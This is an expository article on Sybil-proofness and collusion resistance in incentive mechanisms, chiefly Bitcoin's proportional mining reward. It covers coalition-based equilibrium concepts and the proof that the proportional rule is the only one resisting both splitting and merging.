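# Sybil-proofness and collusion resistance in mining and other incentive mechanisms

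## Mining rewards, identities and what counts as a gain

An incentive mechanism is a rule that turns what participants submit, such as work, bids or reports, into rewards, allocations and payments. On the internet, such a rule usually applies to accounts or cryptographic keys, and an outsider cannot tell whether ten accounts belong to ten people or to one. A participant can therefore try to gain by posing as several, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Participants can also form a coalition, a group that chooses its actions jointly. A mechanism is Sybil-proof, or false-name-proof in auction theory, if no participant gains by using more than one identity. It is collusion-proof if no coalition of a stated kind gains by acting together. Auctions and referral schemes face both problems, as do cryptocurrencies such as Bitcoin, which pay for computing work without identifying the people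 who do it.

### How mining picks a winner

Bitcoin records payments in a chain of blocks, each holding a batch of transactions and a hash of the block before it. A hash function turns any data into a string of bits that looks random. *Bitcoin* (2008), by the pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto, makes the right to add a block depend on a guessing game called proof of work. A miner gathers new transactions into a block, adds an arbitrary number called a nonce, and computes the hash. If the hash starts with enough zero bits, the miner wins. Otherwise, it changes the nonce and tries again. Anyone can check a winning nonce by computing one hash. The winner broadcasts the block, and the other miners check it and start work on the next one. The first transaction in the block pays the winner in new coins, while the other miners get nothing for that block.

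Every guess has the same tiny chance of success, and earlier failures do not improve later chances. A miner who makes 30 of every 100 guesses therefore wins the next block with a probability of 30 per cent. The number of guesses a miner makes per second is its hash rate. If $n$ miners run hash rates $h_1, \ldots, h_n$ and the block pays one unit, miner $i$ can expect

$$p_i = \frac{h_i}{h_1 + h_2 + \cdots + h_n}.$$

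This is the proportional rule. *An Axiomatic Approach to Block Rewards* (Chen, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden, 2019) compares it with other ways of dividing a block's reward.

The protocol also adjusts the puzzle's difficulty so that blocks arrive about every ten minutes on average, however much computing power the miners run. If every miner doubles its machines, the number of guesses doubles but the number of blocks per day stays the same, so miners compete for shares of a total reward that they cannot increase.

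### Keys cost almost nothing

The mining reward goes to a cryptographic key, and a computer can generate a new key in an instant. Nakamoto recommends using a new key pair for each transaction to protect privacy. Here, an identity is an account or key that the mechanism treats as one participant, whoever controls it.

In 2002, before Bitcoin existed, John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* named the attack and argued that a large network has no practical way to rule it out unless a trusted authority vouches for identities. Two strangers can prove directly that they are two only by doing something that one of them could not have done alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time one machine needs for one. But an attacker with a hundred times the resources of the weakest machine the network admits can pass as a hundred participants. If the network tests newcomers one after another instead of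 all at once, the attacker can reuse the same machine for each test and create as many identities as it likes.

A mechanism that pays per identity encourages participants to create extra identities. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, work through an example in which a mechanism splits a reward of 10 equally among all registered identities, each identity costs 0.1 to create, and other people have registered three. One identity earns its owner 10/4 − 0.1 = 2.4, and two earn 20/5 − 0.2 = 3.8. The net gain peaks at about 6.8 with fourteen identities. If identities cost nothing, there is no best number, because one more always increases the owner's payout.

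The Bitcoin paper points out that if each internet address had one vote, anyone who could obtain many addresses could take over the vote. Nakamoto instead tied influence to computing power, so creating extra keys gives a miner no extra guesses at the mining puzzle. Whether this is enough depends on what else the miner can change and what the miner wants.

### Utility, equilibrium and dominance

A participant is whoever makes the decisions behind one or more identities: a hobbyist with one machine, say, or a company with a warehouse of them. Its utility is the quantity it tries to make as large as possible. For a miner the natural candidate is reward minus cost. Arnosti and Weinberg (2018), in *Bitcoin*, a study of why mining power ends up in few hands, use exactly this. Miner $i$ chooses a hash rate $q_i$, pays $c_i$ for each unit of it, and has utility

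$$U_i = \frac{q_i}{q_1 + q_2 + \cdots + q_n} - c_i q_i.$$

The game in which miners choose costly hash rate and share a reward in proportion is the mining contest.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no single participant gains by deviating while the others keep theirs unchanged. Suppose two miners compete for a reward of 100 dollars per block, and running one unit of hash rate over the life of a block costs one dollar. If one miner runs $y$ units, the other's best reply is $\sqrt{100y} - y$. When both run 25 units, each is playing its best reply and nets 50 − 25 = 25 dollars per block on average. A miner who doubled to 50 units would win two thirds of the blocks but net only about 17 dollars, and one who halved to 12.5 units would net about 21.

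However, running 25 units is not a dominant strategy, meaning one that does best whatever the others do, because a miner whose rival ran only 4 units would do better with 16. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna note that when participants share a reward in proportion to what they put in, and each has a limited budget that costs nothing to commit, committing all of it is dominant. A miner with machines already installed and free electricity is in that position and should run everything. *Proof of Work With External Utilities* (2025), which models miners who also earn something outside the blockchain, includes a similar case where the total reward grows in proportion to the total hash rate. Each unit of hash rate then earns the same amount however many others are mining, so a miner can work out its best hash rate without knowing anything about its rivals.

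### Splitting and merging

Chen and colleagues define both attacks as changes to a list of hash rates, one for each key. A Sybil attack replaces one entry with several whose combined hash rate is no greater than the original's. A merger replaces several entries with one whose hash rate is no greater than their combined total. Either attack is profitable if the people behind the altered entries collect more in total than before.

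Suppose three miners with hash rates of 40, 30 and 30 share 100 dollars. If the rule pays every key equally, the largest miner can split into two keys and raise its income from 33 dollars to 50, while the two smaller miners would lose by merging. In general, a merger that reverses a profitable split loses money. Suppose instead that the rule pays everything to the key with the most hash rate. The two smaller miners, who would get nothing separately, can merge into a key with a hash rate of 60 and take the whole 100 dollars, while the largest miner cannot gain by splitting.

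Bitcoin miners often merge by joining mining pools, where they work on blocks under a common name and divide the rewards. Arnosti and Weinberg found that four pools produced more than half of all blocks in late 2018, although the pools' managers did not own all the machines working for them. Miners usually join pools for steadier income. At one block every ten minutes, a miner with a millionth of the total hash rate waits nineteen years on average for its first reward. Miners who mind that wait are risk-averse. Models of mining often assume instead that miners are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average reward. This assumption removes the most obvious reason for pools to exist.

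### Four questions behind any claim of resistance

"No one gains by splitting" and "no one gains by merging" are incomplete statements until their authors have settled four things.

1. Do miners choose their hash rate, or does the analysis take it as given? Over the ten minutes of a single block the machines are already in place, and an attacker can only relabel them or switch some off. That is the setting of Chen and colleagues, where costs drop out. Over months, miners buy and sell machines. Kiffer and Rajaraman (2021), in *HaPPY-Mine*, a proposal for a block reward that shrinks as total hash rate grows, let every miner choose. A merger can then change how much computing the members run as well as whose name is on it.

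2. Do rivals stay put or respond? A rival's best hash rate depends on what it faces, so a merger may lead everyone else to buy or sell machines. Kiffer and Rajaraman compare the equilibrium before a merger with the new one after it, and they remark that earlier definitions of the two properties concern expected reward and not any equilibrium. Splitting can provoke a response too, if the attacker can make a commitment, which means binding its identities in advance to act as independent players. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna have in mind smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and that their owner cannot quietly override. Rivals then react to each identity as a separate competitor.

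3. Is the gain in reward, in profit or in share of blocks? These can move in opposite directions. A miner who finds 10 of every 100 blocks might sacrifice one of them in a manoeuvre that makes the network discard 20 of its rivals' blocks. Its reward falls from 10 blocks to 9, while its share rises from 10 per cent to more than 11 (9 of 79). Selfish mining, the practice of holding back found blocks so that other miners' blocks go to waste, first drew attention as a way to raise that share. Aumayr, Avarikioti and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Reward Allocation via Proportional Splitting*, list six kinds of utility in the literature: reward, reward minus cost, share of all rewards, share minus cost, schemes with deposits and penalties, and income from outside such as bribes.

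4. What can members of a coalition pay each other? Imagine a rule under which two miners with hash rates of 30 and 20 earn 25 dollars each, and would earn 55 together. If they must divide the money in proportion to hash rate, as many pools do, they get 33 and 22, and the smaller miner refuses. A side payment of 4 dollars, passed between them outside the mechanism, leaves them with 29 and 26, and the merger goes ahead. Chen and colleagues therefore define collusion-proofness three times over. The most demanding version allows any division of the proceeds. The other two assume proportional division: one rules out mergers that help somebody and hurt nobody, the other only those that help every member.

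The size of a coalition can also be ambiguous, since "half the miners" can mean half the number of miners or half the hash rate. Arnosti and Weinberg give an example of a mining contest in which the first miner's unit cost is 1/2, the second's 3/4, the third's 7/8, and so on. With ten such miners, all ten take part, but the lowest-cost miner runs just over half the total hash rate and the five highest-cost miners together run about 3 per cent. Nakamoto's condition is that honest participants hold a majority of the computing power, so in this example the lowest-cost miner could break it alone by being dishonest. Papers often remove the ambiguity by assuming that all participants are alike. *Coalition-Safe Equilibria with Virtual Payoffs* (Kiayias and Stouka, 2020), for example, gives each participant equal hashing power. Its count of participants applies to real miners only if each large miner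 is counted as several participants of that size.

Results that go by the same name can answer the four questions quite differently, as three of these works do.

| | Hash rate | Other miners | Gain measured in | Division inside a coalition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Given | Stay put | Expected reward | Any division, or in proportion to hash rate |
| Kiffer and Rajaraman | Chosen at a cost | Move to a new equilibrium | Reward minus cost | Equal parts |
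| Kiayias and Stouka | Set at the start | Follow the protocol | Reward, reward minus cost, or share of rewards | Only the joint total counts |

One early analysis of Bitcoin found that following the protocol was a Nash equilibrium, but the paper that introduced selfish mining found that miners could gain by deviating from it. Kiayias and Stouka attribute the apparent contradiction to different models of the game and different choices of utility.

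## When an equilibrium withstands a group that deviates together

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating alone, but two players who deviate together can still gain a lot. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Halpern, 2008) gives an example in which each of $n$ players chooses 0 or 1. If everyone chooses 0, each player gets 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two get 2 each and the rest get 0. In every other case, all get 0. Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches alone gets 0. But any two players who switch together double their payoff.

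Game theorists have several definitions of an equilibrium that withstands a group deviating together. These definitions differ mostly in what keeps a group united after it forms.

### Strong equilibrium

Robert Aumann introduced the earliest of these definitions in 1959. Aumann (1960), in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information*, restates it: in a strong equilibrium, no coalition can raise the payoff of all its members while everyone outside it plays as before. Write $u_i(s)$ for player $i$'s payoff when the players use the strategies $s$, and $s_{-S}$ for the strategies of those outside a coalition $S$. Then $s$ is a strong equilibrium if there is no coalition $S$ with a joint strategy $s'_S$ such that

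$$u_i(s'_S, s_{-S}) > u_i(s) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in } S.$$

A coalition can have just one member, so every strong equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. A coalition can also include every player, so no other outcome is better for all of them than a strong equilibrium.

In Halpern's game, everyone choosing 0 fails this test. But the game has a strong equilibrium when two players, A and B, choose 1 and the others choose 0. A and B already have the highest payoff in the game, so neither would join a deviation, and the others cannot get anything without them.

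An equilibrium that meets Aumann's condition may still fail if players can make side payments, because the condition compares only the payoffs inside the game. With five players, if A and B went back to choosing 0, they would each drop from 2 to 1, while C, D and E would each rise from 0 to 1. If C, D and E pay 0.7 each and A and B split the 2.1, A and B end up with 2.05 each and the other three with 0.3 each, so all five are better off.

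The prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium. In the version in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* (Moreno and Wooders, 1996), two players get 1 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Defecting gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. It is not strong, because both players would gain by switching to cooperation together.

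Critics usually object that strong equilibrium allows players unlimited private communication, which leaves many games without a strong equilibrium. Braggion, Gatti and colleagues (2015), in *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies*, prove that games with a strong equilibrium in which at least one player randomises have measure zero, so drawing payoffs at random would almost never produce one.

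The result does not rule out strong equilibria. If one combination of definite choices gives every player their highest possible payoff, it is a strong equilibrium, and small changes to the payoffs need not disturb it. The designer of a mechanism also chooses the payoffs rather than drawing them at random. Another option is a weaker requirement. Braggion and colleagues also work with the $k$-strong equilibrium, which has to withstand only coalitions of up to $k$ players, because often only small groups can form.

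Assuming that outsiders keep their strategies fixed is harder to defend when they can see what the coalition is doing, as rival miners often can. Aumann also studied outcomes he called acceptable, where the outsiders can respond to any coalition and stop its members from all getting more. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is acceptable. If one player defects, the other can defect too and hold the first to 0, and the two together cannot both get more than 1. Aumann proved that the acceptable payoffs of a game are exactly the strong-equilibrium payoffs when the players repeat it forever and care about their long-run average. The outsiders' strategies are still fixed in the repeated game, but they can include plans to retaliate.

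### Deviations that fall apart by themselves

Moreno and Wooders object that a strong equilibrium has to resist even deviations that would not last. Once two prisoners have agreed to cooperate, either can defect and get 2 instead of 1. If they cannot bind each other to the agreement, they have little reason to take it seriously, so it should not count against mutual defection.

Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, built a weaker notion for this situation, in which players can talk freely but cannot make binding commitments. The definition of a coalition-proof Nash equilibrium works upwards from small games:

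1. In a game with one player, a strategy is coalition-proof if it gives that player the highest payoff available.
2. In a larger game, a set of strategies is self-enforcing if every smaller coalition's part of it is coalition-proof in the game that the coalition's members play among themselves, with everyone else's strategies fixed.
3. A self-enforcing set of strategies is coalition-proof if no other self-enforcing set is better for every player.

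Moreno and Wooders prove that this is equivalent to ruling out only the self-enforcing deviations that benefit every member of the coalition. A deviation is self-enforcing if no smaller group within the coalition would gain from a further self-enforcing deviation.

With two players, the coalition-proof equilibria are the Nash equilibria that no other Nash equilibrium beats for both. Mutual defection qualifies because it is the only Nash equilibrium of its game. The equilibrium of the two miners in the previous section, who each run 25 units of hash rate and net 25 dollars, also qualifies. It is not strong, because each miner would net 40 dollars if both cut back to 10 units. But it is coalition-proof, because each miner would gain by breaking that agreement. The best reply to a rival who runs 10 units is to run about 22, which nets about 47 dollars.

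That conclusion holds only if the miners cannot bind each other. If each put a deposit in a smart contract and would lose it by exceeding 10 units, the cutback could hold. Two warehouses with one owner would not need a contract to keep to it. Bernheim and colleagues restrict their notion to settings without binding commitments, so it does not rule out deviations by coalitions of this kind.

Some games have no coalition-proof equilibrium either. In an example from Moreno and Wooders, three players each show heads or tails. If all three match, players 1 and 2 each win a penny from player 3; otherwise they each lose a penny to player 3. In one Nash equilibrium, players 1 and 2 show heads and player 3 shows tails, but players 1 and 2 can then both switch to tails and win. They can also gain by deviating together in the other two Nash equilibria, one with heads and tails swapped and one where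 each player tosses a fair coin. Moreno and Wooders show that this game does have a coalition-proof equilibrium if players can coordinate their random choices. Players 1 and 2 follow a single coin toss, player 3 tosses separately, and no coalition can improve on the result. Some other three-player games have no coalition-proof equilibrium even with this coordination.

Xue (1999), in *Negotiation-Proof Nash Equilibrium*, criticizes the assumption that only members of the deviating coalition can move again. In one example, a Nash equilibrium gives the three players 2, 2 and 1. Players 1 and 2 can move together to an outcome that gives 3, 3 and 0, and neither then gains by moving again, so the original equilibrium is not coalition-proof. But player 3 can then switch, which changes the payoffs to 1, 4 and 1. If player 1 foresaw this, they would refuse to join the deviation. In Xue's alternative,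 any coalition can object next, and players judge each move by the outcome they expect once the objections end. The definition is circular by design, since an objection counts only if it leads to an equilibrium that survives objections.

### Limited coalitions and faulty players

Computer scientists usually limit the size of the coalition. Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern did so in 2006, and *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) refines the definitions. An equilibrium is $k$-resilient if no coalition of up to $k$ players has a deviation that benefits every member. It is strongly $k$-resilient if no such coalition has a deviation that benefits even one member. The strong version covers a player who has hijacked other people's machines, or who wins partners over with threats or promises of side payments. The meaning of "$k$-resilient"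 varies between papers. *Gamu Blue* (2024), which presents a tool for analysing such equilibria, uses it for the strong version.

Halpern's game shows that an equilibrium can be $k$-resilient without being strongly $k$-resilient. When A and B choose 1, no coalition of any size can make all its members better off, so the equilibrium is $k$-resilient for every $k$. But A could choose 0 and let C choose 1 instead, and then C would gain 2 and A would lose 2. The equilibrium is therefore not strongly 2-resilient. C could get A to make this swap by threatening A but not by paying A, because compensating A would use up C's whole gain.

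A third test is whether the coalition's total payoff rises, as in the coalition-safe equilibrium of Kiayias and Stouka. This test lies between the other two, because the total must rise if every member gains, and at least one member must gain if the total rises. Kiayias and Stouka defend adding up the rewards by arguing that a coalition of equal units of computing power may be one large miner.

None of these tests checks whether the coalition's members would later betray each other. Abraham and colleagues even let the members pool their private information and talk in secret, because talk alone can break an equilibrium. In one of their examples, player 3 can either pass and get 1, or guess a bit that only player 1 knows, winning 5 if right and losing 5 if wrong. A blind guess averages 0, so player 3 does better by passing. But if player 1 secretly tells player 3 the bit, players 1, 2 and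 3 can all do better on average.

Resilience protects against harm from players who deviate to gain, but not from those who deviate for other reasons, as Halpern's bargaining game shows. If all $n$ players stay at the table, each gets 2. If anyone leaves, those who leave get 1 and those who stay get 0. Since 2 is the highest payoff available, staying is resilient to coalitions of every size, even in the strong sense. Yet if one player leaves for no good reason, everyone who stayed gets 0 instead of 2.

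Such people exist. Halpern cites a study of the file-sharing network Gnutella in which almost 70 per cent of users shared nothing, while the top 1 per cent of hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. Sharing brought those hosts costs and no obvious reward. A player may also have a faulty computer or may misunderstand the game. A set of strategies $s$ is $t$-immune if no group $T$ of up to $t$ players can hurt anyone else, whatever its members do:

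$$u_i(s'_T, s_{-T}) \geq u_i(s) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ outside } T.$$

Staying at the table is not even 1-immune. Leaving is safer, because a player who leaves gets 1 whatever the others do. If everyone plans to leave, only the whole group together can gain by staying, but each player gets half of what they would if everyone stayed.

Immunity is a strong requirement, and a mining contest does not meet it. If one of the two miners doubled its hash rate, it would cut its rival's profit from 25 dollars to about 8. Abraham and colleagues combine the two properties in the $(k,t)$-robust equilibrium. It is $t$-immune, and the members of a coalition of up to $k$ players cannot all gain by deviating, even with the help of $t$ others. A Nash equilibrium is the case $k = 1$, $t = 0$. For larger values, many games have no robust equilibrium, but Halpern points out that some have one if the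 players can use a trusted mediator.

### Replacing a trusted mediator

A mediator collects private information from the players and tells each of them what to do. The players may prefer to do without one and use what economists call cheap talk, which is exchanging non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. Abraham and colleagues ask when cheap talk can reproduce a $(k,t)$-robust equilibrium of the game with a mediator, so that the players take the same actions with the same probabilities. The answer depends on the number of players $n$ and on the tools they have, such as a punishment strategy, which leaves every player worse off than in the equilibrium if all but at most $k + t$ players use it.

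| Number of players | What they need | How good the copy is | Smallest group when $k = t = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n > 3k + 3t$ | Private channels | Exact, in bounded time | 7 |
| $n > 2k + 3t$ | Known utilities and a punishment strategy | Exact, with no fixed time limit | 6 |
| $n > 2k + 2t$ | A way to broadcast to everyone | Nobody gains more than a small $\epsilon$ by deviating | 5 |
| $n > k + 3t$ | Cryptography | Same | 5 |
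| $n > k + t$ | Cryptography and a trusted directory of public keys | Same | 3 |

For every line but the last, Abraham and colleagues prove that below the threshold, some game has an equilibrium that the players cannot reproduce with those tools. In other games, players may still be able to reproduce the equilibrium below the threshold.

The bound of a third comes from a problem called Byzantine agreement. A general tells several soldiers to attack or retreat, and up to $t$ of the group, perhaps including the general, are traitors. The loyal soldiers must all do the same thing, and must obey the general if the general is loyal. A mediator makes this easy, because the general tells the mediator, who tells everyone. If at least a third of the group are traitors, the problem can't be solved without a mediator.

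An example with three people shows why. Soldier B hears "attack" from the general, while soldier C claims to have heard "retreat". If C is lying, B must attack. But if the general gave them different orders, C also hears a report that contradicts the general's order, and if both obeyed the general, B would attack and C would retreat. B cannot tell the two cases apart. The same problem arises in a larger group, where up to a third of the players can take each of the three roles. Players who would profit from breaking the agreement can do as much damage as traitors, so $k$ and $t$ both count, and the condition is $n > 3(k + t)$.

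A directory of public keys removes this obstacle because the general can sign the order and C cannot forge a different one. A punishment strategy helps less because it deters players who care about their payoff but not those who may do anything, so the threshold falls from $3k + 3t$ to $2k + 3t$. A protocol that relies on punishment also cannot have a fixed last round of messages, because a player who already knew the answer could mislead the others in that round without fear of punishment.

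The bound of a half comes from secret sharing. To replace the mediator, the players can split a secret into $n$ shares so that any $k + t$ of them reveal nothing, but any $k + t + 1$ recover it. If $k + t$ players withhold their shares, the other $n - (k + t)$ must still be able to recover the secret, so $n - (k + t) > k + t$, which gives $n > 2(k + t)$.

All these thresholds are numbers of players. If one person can register any number of keys, no limit on $k$ or $t$ is credible. A trusted directory of keys reintroduces the authority that Douceur thought a large network needed.

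### Truthful reports from groups

The notions so far apply to particular strategies in a game, whereas group strategyproofness is a property of a mechanism that asks people for their preferences. A mechanism is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. It is group strategyproof if no coalition can gain by misreporting together, whatever the outsiders report.

*Combinatorial Cost Sharing* (2017) gives an example of a mechanism that withstands deviations by one person but not by a group. Suppose two people each value a service at 0.6. The mechanism serves both only if their reported values add up to more than 1.5, and serves one alone only if that person reports more than 1. If both report truthfully, neither is served. If only one claims 1.1, that person is served but pays 0.9, which is more than the service is worth to them. If both claim 1.1, each pays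 0.5 and gains 0.1.

Group strategyproofness also has a weak and a strong version, and *Fair and Truthful Mechanisms for Dichotomous Valuations* (2020) presents both. The weak version rules out joint lies that benefit every member of the group. The strong version also rules out lies that benefit one member and hurt none, as when someone gives up a claim to an item they would not have received anyway so that a friend can have it. This is still less demanding than strong $k$-resilience, which rules out deviations that benefit one member even if they hurt another.

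The main objection to requiring resistance to group deviations is that few useful mechanisms have it. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (2026) finds that a rule for combining people's preferred intervals into one is weakly group strategyproof only if it fixes one end of the result in advance or essentially follows a single person. By contrast, *Strong Observable Substitutability and the Cumulative Offer Mechanism* (2026) identifies a condition in matching markets under which any mechanism of the kind it studies that is strategyproof for individuals is also weakly group strategyproof.

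Neither version covers joint lies that benefit every member only after a side payment. Such payments are an obvious way to collude in auctions, where bidders already deal in money.

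## Rewards proportional to work, and why they resist both attacks

Bitcoin's proportional rule gives miners no reason to split or merge, whereas most reward rules encourage one or the other. Chen and colleagues prove that it is the only rule that does this while treating all keys alike and always paying out the whole reward. Their theorem covers a single block, during which nobody buys machines, and assumes that miners care only about their average reward. Miners who dislike risk gain by merging, which helps explain why most of them have joined pools.

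### The properties as formulas

An allocation rule takes a list of hash rates $h = (h_1, \ldots, h_n)$, one for each key, and gives key $i$ an expected reward $x_i(h)$ out of a block reward of 1. Rewards cannot be negative, so the protocol never charges a miner. The hash rates are whole numbers, but the unit they are measured in can be arbitrarily small.

A rule is symmetric if rewards depend only on hash rates, so that two keys that swap hash rates also swap rewards. A rule that always paid the alphabetically first key would not be symmetric. A rule is strongly budget-balanced if the rewards always add up to exactly 1, and weakly budget-balanced if they can also add up to less, with the protocol keeping the rest.

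A Sybil attack replaces key $i$ with a set $S$ of keys that have no more hash rate in total, which gives a new list $h'$. The rule is Sybil-proof if, for every list and every such attack,

$$\sum_{j \in S} x_j(h') \leq x_i(h).$$

A merger replaces the keys of a coalition $T$, whose hash rates add up to $h_T$, with a single key, marked $*$, that has no more than $h_T$. The most demanding of the three versions of collusion-proofness requires that the joint reward never rises:

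$$x_*(h') \leq \sum_{j \in T} x_j(h).$$

Under proportional sharing, each member receives $r_i = x_*(h') \cdot h_i / h_T$. The strong version requires that whenever one member gains ($r_i > x_i(h)$), another loses. The weak version requires only that at least one member does not gain. A rule that satisfies one version also satisfies any less demanding version.

If we take hash rates as given, we count only the reward and ignore any electricity an attacker saves. In the earlier example, two miners each spend 25 dollars to compete for 100 dollars. They collect the whole reward between them whether or not they merge, so merging gains them nothing by this measure. But a single owner could collect the same 100 dollars with one unit of hash rate, saving 49 of the 50 dollars the two miners spend.

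Costs can reverse a result in other systems too. *Blockchain Nash Dynamics and the Pursuit of Compliance* (Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias, 2022) studies proof of stake, where a participant's influence depends on the coins it owns instead of its computing power. When rewards depend only on stake and taking part costs almost nothing, participants have no reason to break the protocol's rules. When costs are significant, they have a reason to break the rules by staying offline, because they still collect the same reward.

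### Three rules for the same three miners

Suppose one miner has a hash rate of 4 and two others have 1 each, or (4, 1, 1) for short. Chen and colleagues compare the proportional rule with two alternatives. One pays miners in proportion to the squares of their hash rates, and the other in proportion to the square roots:

$$x_i = \frac{h_i^2}{\sum_j h_j^2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad x_i = \frac{\sqrt{h_i}}{\sum_j \sqrt{h_j}}.$$

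The squares are 16, 1 and 1, so under the first alternative the largest miner gets 16/18 of the reward. The square roots are 2, 1 and 1, so under the second it gets half.

| Reward in proportion to | Rewards at (4, 1, 1) | Largest miner's total if it splits into four keys | Small miners' total if they merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash rate | 0.667, 0.167, 0.167 | 0.667, as before | 0.333, as before |
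| Square of hash rate | 0.889, 0.056, 0.056 | Falls from 0.889 to 0.667 | Rises from 0.111 to 0.200 |
| Square root of hash rate | 0.500, 0.250, 0.250 | Rises from 0.500 to 0.667 | Falls from 0.500 to 0.414 |

Under the squares rule, merging raises each small miner's income from 0.056 to 0.1. Every member gains when the merged miners share their reward proportionally, so the rule fails even the weak version of collusion-proofness.

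Under the same rule, whether miners merge also depends on how they divide the proceeds. If the largest miner merges with one of the small ones, their joint reward rises slightly, from 0.944 to 0.962. Proportional sharing would give the largest miner four fifths of that, or 0.769, which is less than the 0.889 it earns alone, so it would refuse. The merger would happen only if the small miner handed over most of its share as a side payment.

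Suppose a rule gives each key a weight $f(h_i)$ and divides the reward in proportion to the weights. If two keys together weigh less than one key with their combined hash rate, their owners gain by merging. If they weigh more, the owner of the combined key gains by splitting. Both attacks are unprofitable only if the combined key's weight always equals the sum of the two weights, which means $f$ is proportional to hash rate.

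*On Fairness in Voting Consensus Protocols* (2020) applies this test to networks that reach agreement by polling a random sample of computers. If every answer counts equally, the scheme withstands both splitting and merging only when each computer's chance of being sampled is proportional to its weight in the network. Sampling all computers with equal probability and correcting for weight afterwards fails for at least some sample sizes.

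Bitcoin's puzzle produces the proportional rule automatically, but Chen and colleagues describe how a protocol could apply almost any other rule by estimating hash rates. Suppose a full solution to the puzzle needs 70 zero bits. The protocol also accepts partial solutions, which need only 60 and so are found 1,024 times as often. Miners publish the partial solutions they find. When someone finds a full solution, the protocol counts each key's partial solutions since the last block, treats the counts as hash rates and pays out under the chosen rule.

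With about 1,000 partial solutions per block, a miner with 1 per cent of the total hash rate would find 10 on average, give or take 3. With 100,000, it would find 1,000, give or take about 30. By making the partial puzzle easier, the designer can therefore bring payments as close as desired to any rule in which small changes in hash rate cause only small changes in reward. Chen and colleagues leave aside whether miners could gain by delaying the publication of their solutions.

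### Why no other rule passes

The uniqueness proof starts with lists in which every key has a hash rate of 1. Symmetry gives all $n$ keys the same reward, and strong budget balance makes that reward $1/n$. The proof then covers lists with one larger miner, then two, and so on. Each step splits a larger miner into keys with a hash rate of 1, which produces a list that an earlier step covered.

Suppose a rule with all the required properties pays the largest miner in (4, 1, 1) 0.8. If that miner splits into four keys of size 1, there are six equal keys, and each gets 1/6. If those four keys belonged to four different people, they could merge to return to (4, 1, 1) and collect 0.8, or 0.2 each. This is more than 1/6, so the rule is not collusion-proof.

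Suppose instead that the rule pays the largest miner 0.6. That miner can then split into four keys and collect 4/6, so the rule is not Sybil-proof. Only a reward of 4/6 makes both attacks unprofitable. The two small miners divide the remaining 2/6 equally, because the rule is symmetric and pays out everything.

The argument works for any list of hash rates. If the total hash rate is $H$ and a miner with hash rate $h_i$ gets more than $h_i/H$, then $h_i$ separate miners of size 1 would gain by merging. If the miner gets less, it would gain by splitting into $h_i$ keys of size 1. For (4, 2), splitting the larger miner gives (1, 1, 1, 1, 2), which has only one miner above size 1, so the previous step already covers this list.

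The miners who merge in this proof all have the same hash rate, so dividing the reward in proportion to hash rate gives them equal shares, and all of them gain. The theorem therefore requires only the weak version of collusion-proofness, although the proportional rule satisfies the strongest. Both attack conditions are necessary, because the squares rule satisfies every condition except collusion-proofness, and the square-root rule satisfies every condition except Sybil-proofness.

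### When the protocol keeps part of the reward

Under weak budget balance, more rules pass. A generalized proportional rule multiplies everyone's proportional share by a factor $c(H)$ between 0 and 1 that depends on the total hash rate:

$$x_i(h) = c(H) \cdot \frac{h_i}{H}, \qquad H = h_1 + \cdots + h_n.$$

The factor is always 1 under Bitcoin's rule and always 0 under a rule that never pays anyone. If attackers split or merge without switching anything off, $H$ stays the same, so neither the factor nor their combined share changes.

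However, the factor must not fall as the total hash rate rises, because an attacker can also switch machines off. Suppose that $c(10) = 1$ and $c(11) = 0.9$. A lone miner with a hash rate of 11 gets 0.9, but would get the whole reward by running only 10. Sybil-proofness rules this out because it covers every replacement whose hash rate is no greater than the original's. If the factor never falls, switching machines off can't increase either the miner's share or the amount divided among miners.

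This condition comes from the extreme case of a list with only one miner, which the axioms cover because they apply to every possible list. With the same numbers, a miner with 5 of the 11 units has no reason to switch one off, since its reward would fall from about 0.41 to 0.40. Kiffer and Rajaraman's HaPPY-Mine, whose reward shrinks as total hash rate grows, fails this test and has to be judged by a different one that accounts for costs and equilibrium.

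Chen and colleagues prove that the generalized proportional rules are the only symmetric, weakly budget-balanced and Sybil-proof rules that also satisfy strong collusion-proofness. If only weak collusion-proofness is required, other rules also qualify. Their example follows the proportional rule unless one miner has more than half of the total hash rate, in which case that miner gets its proportional share and the others get nothing.

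At (4, 1, 1), this rule pays the largest miner 4/6 and leaves the remaining 2/6 unpaid. The largest miner gains nothing by splitting, because two keys of size 2 would also collect 4/6 in total. The two small miners gain nothing by merging, because they would still face a majority miner. If all three merge, they collect the full reward and divide it into 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. This violates the strong version of collusion-proofness, because the small miners gain and nobody loses, but not the weak version, because the largest miner only breaks even.

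The example also shows where the earlier proof fails if the protocol can keep some of the money. Splitting and merging still determine what the larger miners get, but subtraction no longer determines what the miners of size 1 get. Chen and colleagues fix this by considering a merger of all the miners. If the two small miners at (4, 1, 1) got less than $c(6)/6$ each, all three miners could merge, and the small ones would gain without the large one losing anything. If they got more than that, a lone miner with a hash rate of 6 could increase its reward by splitting into keys of 4, 1 and 1.

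### Other ways to single out Bitcoin's rule

In *Bitcoin: An Axiomatic Approach and an Impossibility Theorem*, Leshno and Strack (2020) derive the same rule from three axioms: miners are anonymous, have no incentive to consolidate, and have no incentive to assume fake identities. Any protocol that satisfies them must have the same reward scheme as Bitcoin.

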